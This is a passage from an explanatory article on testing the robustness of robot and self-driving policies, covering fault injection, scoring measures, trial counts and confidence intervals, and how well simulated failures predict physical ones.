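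The objects a task requires also have to be visible. The researchers replayed a demonstration of each task under every camera displacement and checked whether the camera could see them. In 5 percent of the episodes with altered cameras, at least one required object was almost never in view. The benchmark lists these episodes but keeps them, partly because the wrist camera may still show the object. The check also showed that hidden objects don't explain some low scores. OpenVLA-OFT completed only 23 percent of LIBERO-Goal trials at the fourth level of camera movement, although every required object was in view.

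Mistakes in the test software can make a policy look fragile. In an early run of X-VLA, the test software converted the policy's absolute commands into relative ones, and its fault-free success rates on the four suites were 26, 1, 57 and 3 percent. The researchers traced these results to the conversion and discarded the run. A tester should therefore reproduce a policy's published fault-free score before adding faults.

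Another useful check is to make a change that can't affect the policy. NORA doesn't use the wrist camera, yet 30 of its 2,000 outcomes changed when the researchers moved that camera. They never found the cause, and they don't interpret differences that small.

The researchers also left out delayed commands, a fault that was fair in this sense but, in their view, tested the wrong thing. In a pilot test, executing commands 400 milliseconds late cut OpenVLA-OFT's success from 97 to 1 percent, but software around the policy can fix this by waiting for the arm to settle before requesting new actions. Leaving out delay makes sense for comparing policies, but the canteen is buying a complete robot and should test delay with whatever software the robot comes with.

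### Four ways to score the same trials

In this example with invented numbers, a tester runs two systems from the same 100 starting arrangements, once without a fault and once with the side camera turned by 8 degrees.

| Result of the two trials | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 57 | 36 |
| Succeeds only without the fault | 33 | 24 |
| Succeeds only with the fault | 3 | 14 |
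| Fails in both | 7 | 26 |

System A therefore has 90 clean successes and 60 with the fault, while system B has 60 and 50. Four common measures rank them differently:

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute success with the fault | 60% | 50% | A |
| Drop from clean success | 30 points | 10 points | B |
| Unpaired retention | 60/90 = 67% | 50/60 = 83% | B |
| Paired retention | 57/90 = 63% | 36/60 = 60% | A |

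Absolute success matters most to the canteen because it wants mugs on the shelf. The drop in success favours system B partly because B had fewer successes to lose. Unpaired retention divides total successes with the fault by total successes without it, so B's 14 new successes offset more than half of its 24 losses. Paired retention counts only the arrangements that a system solved without the fault, and measures the share of those it still solves with the fault.

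Paired retention can overstate the effect of a fault, because a policy that chooses its actions partly at random may fail an arrangement the second time even without one. If system B repeated its 60 successful clean trials with new random seeds and solved only 45, its baseline would be 75 percent, and the fault would explain only the fall from 75 to 60 percent. Repeating some clean trials measures this variation with little extra work. Publishing all four counts lets readers calculate whichever measure they need.

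Rankings change in real tests too. On the fixture and navigation tasks of MAIL-Bench, Jiang and colleagues' camera-loss benchmark, GR00T N1.5 had slightly higher clean success than π0.5 (38.6 against 36.0 percent). But when both third-person cameras failed at the 60 percent mark, π0.5 had higher paired retention (60.2 against 39.8 percent).

### The worst condition

An average over many faults can hide one that makes the robot fail almost every time. Cosmos Policy had the second-best average in *LIBERO-RIG*, but it succeeded in only 4 percent of trials at 5 commands a second, so it would rarely work for a buyer whose controller runs at that rate.

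*LIBERO-RIG* therefore also reports tolerances, which a technician can use to check a camera bracket. A tolerance is the largest change a model withstands before its success rate first falls below 80 percent. π0.5 tolerates a 15-degree turn of the scene camera but only a 4-degree twist of the wrist camera, with a 1-centimetre shift.

The lowest of many scores is partly due to chance. Even if 35 conditions were equally hard, chance would still put one of them last. The tester should rerun the worst condition with new trials and report the new result.

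### How many trials are enough?

A success rate is hard to interpret without a trial count. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands stated how many trials a rate was based on. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals, assuming independent trials.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 successes in 10 trials | 70% | 35% to 93% |
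| 20 successes in 20 trials | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 385 successes in 500 trials | 77% | 73% to 81% |
| No harmful failures in 300 trials | 0% | 0% to about 1% |

The first interval uses the exact binomial method. The Wilson method, a common approximation that *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses, gives a slightly narrower interval of 40 to 89 percent.

The last row gives a one-sided upper limit. If the true rate of harmful failure is p, the probability of seeing none in 300 trials is (1 − p)<sup>300</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful failure. Even with this result, an arm that moves 500 mugs a day could do harm about five times a day.

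Comparing two systems can take hundreds of trials. *Physical AI* calculates that each policy needs about 356 independent trials for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60 and 70 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), one policy succeeds in 15 of 18 trials (83 percent) and another in 11 of 17 (65 percent). If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is still an 11 percent probability that the second policy is better.

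Stopping a comparison as soon as one system appears to be ahead makes ordinary confidence intervals and significance tests unreliable. Sequential tests remain valid when testers check the results repeatedly. *Physical AI* cites one that works with 10 to 50 trials and needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than comparable methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded scores, which carry more information than success or failure.

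A harmful fault can still produce a large p-value if the test has too few trials. *LIBERO-RIG* instead requires the whole 95 percent interval for retention to lie above 95 percent. When results were pooled over models and changes, the mildest level passed, with an interval of 97.8 to 98.4 percent, and the second level failed, with an interval of 89.6 to 91.6 percent.

### Ten tasks and five hundred trials

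These calculations assume independent trials, but each *LIBERO-RIG* condition has ten tasks with 50 trials each. If a policy can't grasp a certain bowl from a new angle, it may fail all 50 trials of that task for the same reason. The later trials then add little information about how it would do on other tasks.

Grouping trials by task makes the interval around the success rate much wider. The pooled success rate at the middle severity level comes from 168,000 trials, which give an interval of 76.5 to 76.9 percent if treated as independent. Drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the trials of each chosen task together, and recalculating the rate 5,000 times gave an interval of 74.2 to 78.9 percent. This is about twelve times as wide, roughly what 1,200 independent trials would give. It may still be too narrow, because each suite has only ten tasks.

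The tester can solve this problem by adding tasks, but not by adding trials of the same tasks. In the canteen, a claim about unfamiliar mugs depends mainly on how many different mugs the tester tries. For claims about a single task, *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials, because ten trials leave an uncertainty of about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50 percent.

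### When to use a paired test

When two systems start from the same arrangements, the tester should compare their results on each one. This removes much of the variation caused by some arrangements being harder than others. Arrangements that both systems solve, or both fail, contribute nothing to the difference, as *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) explains for its own paired trials.

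In the invented data, system A succeeded 60 times with the camera turned and system B 50 times. Suppose both succeeded on 48 arrangements, only A on 12 and only B on 2. If the systems were equally good, each of the 14 arrangements on which they differ would be equally likely to favor A or B. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would then have a probability of about 1.3 percent, which is the p-value from the exact form of McNemar's test. A test that ignores the pairing compares only 60 with 50 and gives a p-value of about 16 percent.

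If the two systems faced different arrangements, their trials can't be paired, so the tester needs an unpaired test. If the trials come from a few tasks, the comparison should use one difference per task. *LIBERO-RIG* randomly assigns plus and minus signs to the ten task differences and calculates how often their average would be as large as the real one. π0.5 ranked first on LIBERO-Long at the middle severity level, but its lead over five other models wasn't statistically significant.

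### Combinations of faults

Seven faults at five levels each give 35 single-fault conditions, or 17,500 trials at 500 per condition. The 21 possible pairs of faults each have 25 combinations of levels, which gives 525 conditions and 262,500 trials. At one minute per trial, a real robot arm running continuously would need about 12 days for the single faults and six months for the pairs. Triples would take more than four years.

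Skipping pairs is risky, since pairs of perturbations in LIBERO-Plus often did more harm than their separate effects predict. The tester can start with pairs that share a cause. For example, a knock may turn the camera and loosen its cable, and a failed lamp darkens the picture and makes the camera use longer exposures. Testing all 21 pairs at only the middle level takes 10,500 trials, or about a week. The tester can then run the other levels for pairs that do more harm than the single faults predict.

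If each of 500 trials uses a pair drawn at random from the 525, the tester can estimate the average success rate over all pairs to within about 4 percentage points. But most pairs get one trial or none, so the tester can't tell which ones are dangerous.

### Searching for failures

A search uses earlier results to choose the next trial. For example, *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses an optimizer to search for small changes in an object's shape that make a policy fail. This can find weaknesses that random sampling would probably miss, but the share of trials that fail depends mostly on how the search chose them.

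The choice of test conditions can change a robot's score, as Kim (2026) shows in *ROBOGATE*, a testing framework from the company AgentAI. A scripted controller for a simulated Franka arm succeeded in 33.3 percent of 10,000 trials spread evenly over eight properties, such as friction and mass. The same controller succeeded in 63.9 percent of a second set of 10,000 trials, which concentrated on the region where success was neither very likely nor very unlikely and always included at least one obstacle. Focusing on this region raised the score here, probably because much of the full range was too hard for the controller. Neither figure is the success rate to expect in a factory, where these conditions would occur in different proportions.

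If the tester knows how often each condition occurs in use, the results can be reweighted:

failure rate in use = Σ<sub>c</sub> (share of operating time in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)

Suppose the canteen is dim 2 percent of the time, but the tester runs half of 200 trials in dim light. The arm fails in 40 of the 100 dim trials and 5 of the 100 normal ones. The raw failure rate is 22.5 percent. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs in the canteen gives 0.02 × 40 + 0.98 × 5, or 5.7 percent. The weighted rate still assumes that failures in the test resemble failures in the canteen.

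Reweighting doesn't work for an optimizer that keeps moving toward failure, because the few extreme cases it finds don't represent any known share of operating time. Such a case is still valuable if the failure recurs. The tester should rerun the case with new random seeds, since a search also picks out runs that failed by chance, and then check whether the condition could arise in the canteen. Finding no failure is weaker evidence than finding one, because a better search might have succeeded.

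## Do simulated failures predict failures in the physical world?

In a simulator, a tester can crash a car without hurting anyone, restore the exact starting state, change one property by a known amount and run far more trials than a laboratory could with real machines. Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026), in *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, tested 600 perturbations on a simulated rover but only 60 on the physical one, because each physical run needed manual set-up, battery checks and a reset.

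A simulator contains only the physics and faults that its developers put in. It usually simplifies friction and contact, so a mug may slip from a real gripper but not from a simulated one. Simulated fog and glare leave out some effects of real optics. Many simulators pause while the policy computes, so slow computation doesn't delay the robot's response. A loose camera cable may cause flicker, late frames and a driver restart at once, whereas a simulated camera failure often just removes the image.

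Even in ordinary movement, a simulated arm can differ from the real one. In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) replayed a real arm's commands in a simulator, using the simulator's default controller, and the simulated arm took a visibly different path. They rebuilt the controller and adjusted 14 values for joint friction and motor inertia to bring the paths closer together.

### Ranking systems and predicting failure rates

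A simulator can rank systems correctly and still be wrong about how often they fail. The success rates in this example are invented:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Q | 70% | 85% | 75% |
| R | 40% | 55% | 45% |

Simulator A ranks the policies correctly, and its scores correlate perfectly with the real ones. But it predicts a 5 percent failure rate for policy P, and the real rate is 20 percent. Simulator B gets the average right but wrongly ranks policy Q above policy P.

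Researchers often report the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Simulator B has a Pearson correlation of 0.92, although it would lead a buyer to choose the wrong policy. Its Spearman correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is 0.5.

*SimFoundry* (2026) adds the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights ranking mistakes by the real difference in performance. For each policy, it takes the largest real performance gap between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these gaps over all policies. In the example, P and Q each have a gap of 10 points and R has none, so simulator B's MMRV is (0.10 + 0.10 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.067.

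None of these measures reveals simulator A's error. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a paper on surgical robots, therefore also uses the mean bias error, which is the average difference between simulated and real success. This average is 15 points for simulator A. It is zero for simulator B, even though all three of B's scores are wrong, because its errors cancel out.

### Agreement on ordinary tasks

Recent simulators can rank policies well when nobody introduces a fault. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compares simulated results with those from 752 real picking tasks in RoboArena, a network of stations that test policies on physical robots. The Pearson correlation was 0.96 and the Spearman correlation 0.98. Results for opening and closing objects were less certain because there were fewer real trials.

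Some newer simulators are learned world models, like the one MINT uses to predict missing camera images. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaced RoboArena's physical scenes with such a model. Across eight policies, its scores correlated closely with the real leaderboard (Pearson 0.989, Spearman 0.970), and the comparison took 100 hours of computation on an H100 graphics processor. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports accurate rankings for eight versions of one policy across 80 combinations of scene and instruction.

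The predicted success rates can still be too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared a learned simulator with real robots on four tasks, each with 20 starting arrangements. Simulated and real scores correlated strongly, but policies scored slightly higher in the simulator. The researchers argue that a policy with a large lead in the simulator probably also leads in reality. That is a reasonable case for using the simulator to rank policies, but not for using it to estimate failure rates. The starting arrangements also resembled the simulator's training data, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar scenes.

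Sedlacek and colleagues point out that learned simulators also don't let a tester precisely set an object's mass or the scene's lighting, and don't guarantee correct physics. A tester who wants to make a mug 200 grams heavier, for example, needs a conventional simulator.

Some simulators have had very little physical validation. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking against real robots on one task with three policies. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and on real robots, and one failed in both. This agreement is encouraging, but a poor simulator could easily produce the same result.

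### Does the agreement extend to perturbed tasks?

Sedlacek and colleagues compared nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated runs across three VLA models, seven tasks and five visual and physical perturbations. They found strong correlations between the two, both overall and under each perturbation. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies on three tasks, tested at several levels of difference from the training conditions.

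Correlations like these can combine results from easy and hard conditions. Correctly predicting that every policy does worse in a hard condition then raises the correlation, even if the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order in that condition.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by ranking five policies separately under each kind of perturbation. The researchers matched nine tabletop tasks on a real arm with versions in three simulators and ran 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The table shows the Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings.

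| Perturbation | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, contrast and lighting | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Object layout | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Reworded instruction | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.50 | not tested | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real tests under reworded instructions, but its ranking under visual changes was unrelated to the real one. A simulator that ranks policies correctly under one perturbation may therefore not do so under another. These correlations are also imprecise, because they compare only five policies and each real success rate rests on about 45 trials. A random order of five policies would reach a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12 percent of the time.

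The simulators also differed in which perturbations did the most harm. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes did by far the most harm. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena might therefore work on the wrong weakness.

Training the policies a little more in REALM raised the average ranking correlation from 0.70 to 0.875. The researchers think the extra training separates a policy's real weaknesses from its unfamiliarity with the simulator. They warn that too much of it can hide those weaknesses, because the policy starts to repeat fixed movements.

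Simulated and real-world results thus seem to agree less under perturbation than in the best studies of ordinary tasks, though the studies used different policies and simulators, which may explain part of the gap. None of these comparisons covers dead cameras, delays or spoofing. The real-robot trials that accompanied MAIL-Bench and VLALagBench showed effects in the same direction as their simulations, but ten and five runs per condition, respectively, are too few to establish how closely the two agree.

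### A safe result in simulation

Sohail and colleagues tested whether individual failures carry over. Their rover used a neural network to follow a taped track, and they added small patches of noise to its camera images. Half of the 60 perturbations they chose for the physical robot had made the simulated rover leave the track, and half had not. Each ran twice in the simulator and once on the real rover, which gives 120 comparisons:

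| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

The simulator's failure predictions were right 95 percent of the time, but the real rover also left the track in 28 of the 59 comparisons (47 percent) where the simulator predicted a safe run. The simulator predicted only 67 percent of the real failures.

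The two tracks had different shapes, which probably explains some of the missed failures. The simulated track was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room for the rover to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the results would generalise. Because the shapes differed, the experiment can't separate failures missed because of simulator errors from those missed because the real track was harder.

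### Physical faults on a robot arm

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA: On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, tested policies on a real Fairino FR5 arm. They trained π0 on recorded demonstrations while adding the action errors and input changes that increased its training error the most. Their method, also called RobustVLA, is unrelated to the trial-and-error method of the same name tested earlier against random movement errors.

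Only some of the faults in the real-robot test were physical:

| Part of the system | What the researchers changed | How |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | A neon light and irrelevant objects | Physically |
| Movement | Motor calibration and interference in serial communication | On the real robot's control system |
| Instruction | Speech with dialect, unusual word order or irrelevant remarks | Real speech, through speech recognition |
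| Camera images | Noise, dead pixels, blur, colour changes, rotation and shifts | In software |

They left out external pushes, which they had simulated with a force of 200 newtons, because these could damage the arm.

The arm performed four tasks, such as putting bread on a plate, with ten trials per task for each row of the table. Without perturbations, all methods succeeded in every trial. With perturbations, RobustVLA's success rate was 65.6 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative when each policy learned from 25 demonstrations. In simulation, its average lead over the original π0 was only 14 points.

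The method that did better in simulation therefore also did better in the physical tests, but by a much larger margin. The difference in training data may explain much of the increase. With 100 demonstrations instead of 25, π0's success rate under perturbation on the first task rose from 37.5 to 65.0 percent, while RobustVLA's rose only from 92.5 to 95.0 percent.

Changes to lighting barely affected π0 in simulation, where its success rate fell from 96.0 to 94.3 percent. On the real arm, Guo and colleagues list the neon light among the causes of failure. But they combined the trials with added light and added objects, so the results don't isolate the effect of light. The results also don't isolate the effects of motor calibration or serial interference.

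### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 41 camera and 31 lidar perturbations on a Volkswagen Passat. The car drove itself at 20 kilometres an hour along a public street with curves, parked cars and no lane markings. Software simulated the faults by altering the live sensor data before it reached the driving system.

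The researchers tested two driving systems. One used a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. The other, Autoware Mini, detected obstacles with lidar and had separate planning and control software. The researchers first ran each perturbation on recorded data, then checked whether the car's computer could apply it fast enough. These checks left 36 camera and 20 lidar perturbations for the road. They began testing at the highest severity and lowered it only after a failure.

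At least 15 of the 36 camera perturbations caused a failure at some severity. The next table lists some of them with their offline effect, which is the mean squared change in the steering command, averaged over severities.

| Camera perturbation | Offline effect | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Erratic steering at the start, at severities 2 to 5 |
| False colours | 1.76 | Collision at severities 3 to 5, after 13 to 57% of the route |
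| Sun glare | 1.27 | Too little steering at severities 3 to 5, after about half the route |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at severity 5 |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Too much steering at severities 3 to 5 |
| Pixelation | 0.10 | Too much steering at severity 5, after 72% of the route |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at severity 5, after 96% of the route |

Offline results predicted on-road results poorly. Their Spearman correlation with the failure rate was 0.56 for the camera system, and none of the five worst cases offline was among the five worst on the road. The paper reports one outcome per severity, so some borderline results may be due to chance.

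For the lidar system, 16 of the 20 perturbations caused a failure, usually a collision. The correlation between lost detections and failure was only 0.40. Randomly removing lidar points and reducing the number of laser beams both left about three-quarters of the original detections, but only reducing the beams caused collisions. Adding uniform noise left 94 percent of detections, yet one run failed after 10 percent of the route. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed parked cars briefly disappearing from the detections and reappearing. An average over all frames hides these gaps, which may have prevented the planner from settling on a path.

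The study found that open-loop scores predict road behaviour poorly. It did not include a simulator comparison, so the results don't show whether a closed-loop simulator would do equally badly.

They then tested the camera network in real conditions, with three runs each on wet ground, with mud on the windscreen, in low sun and with raindrops. The original network completed one of the 12 runs. A version trained further on artificially perturbed images completed all 12. This suggests that even crude artificial faults can prepare a network for real ones. However, both versions had trained on the same street, and no control network received the same amount of further training on unperturbed images.

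The raindrop results also show that an artificial fault can give false reassurance. The original network completed its route with the strongest software raindrops but failed all three runs with real ones. The real-weather route was longer, and the tests took place on different days, so the real drops may not be the only reason for the failures.

### Between a simulator and an open road

Several intermediate tests make some parts of the system real while keeping others under control.

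| Test | What is real | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of a recorded fault | The sensor data, including the fault | Any effect of the system's actions on later data |
| Real computer with simulated sensors | The computer and its delays | Real sensors, vehicle and surroundings |
| Software faults on a real vehicle | The vehicle, its computer and the road | The physical cause of the fault |
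| Closed-course trial | The vehicle and, if the tester creates it physically, the fault | Ordinary traffic and many rare conditions |

Replaying recorded sensor data is a good way to test fault detection. If a car has recorded ten minutes of low sun, testers can run every new software version on the same recording and measure when each one raises an alarm.

Hardware-in-the-loop testing runs the vehicle's real computer on simulated sensor data. In its closed-loop form, a simulator sends sensor data to the computer, receives its commands and calculates what the sensors would report next. The simulator has to run in real time so that delays in the computer's processing affect the simulated vehicle. Lambertenghi and colleagues used a more limited version, which replayed recordings on the car's computer to measure processing delays. One snow simulation took about 36 seconds per lidar scan, against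 a limit of 0.2 seconds, while a simplified version took less than 2 milliseconds.

On a closed course, testers can use real smoke, standing water or a dirty lens, with soft obstacles and a safety driver. Although such trials are expensive, they should include a random sample of the cases that passed in simulation as well as those that failed. In the rover results, almost half of the comparisons that simulation had rated safe ended in a physical failure.

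Paired physical trials can also correct a simulated success rate. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90 percent of 10,000 simulated trials. The tester repeats 50 of them on the real robot, where the policy succeeds in 38, compared with 45 in the simulator. The real success rate is 14 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate is 76 percent. If the real and simulated outcomes differ in nine of the 50 trials, the 95 percent margin of error is about 11 points either way. The 50 real trials alone would give a margin of about 12 points, so the simulated trials add little precision unless the simulator predicts individual outcomes well.
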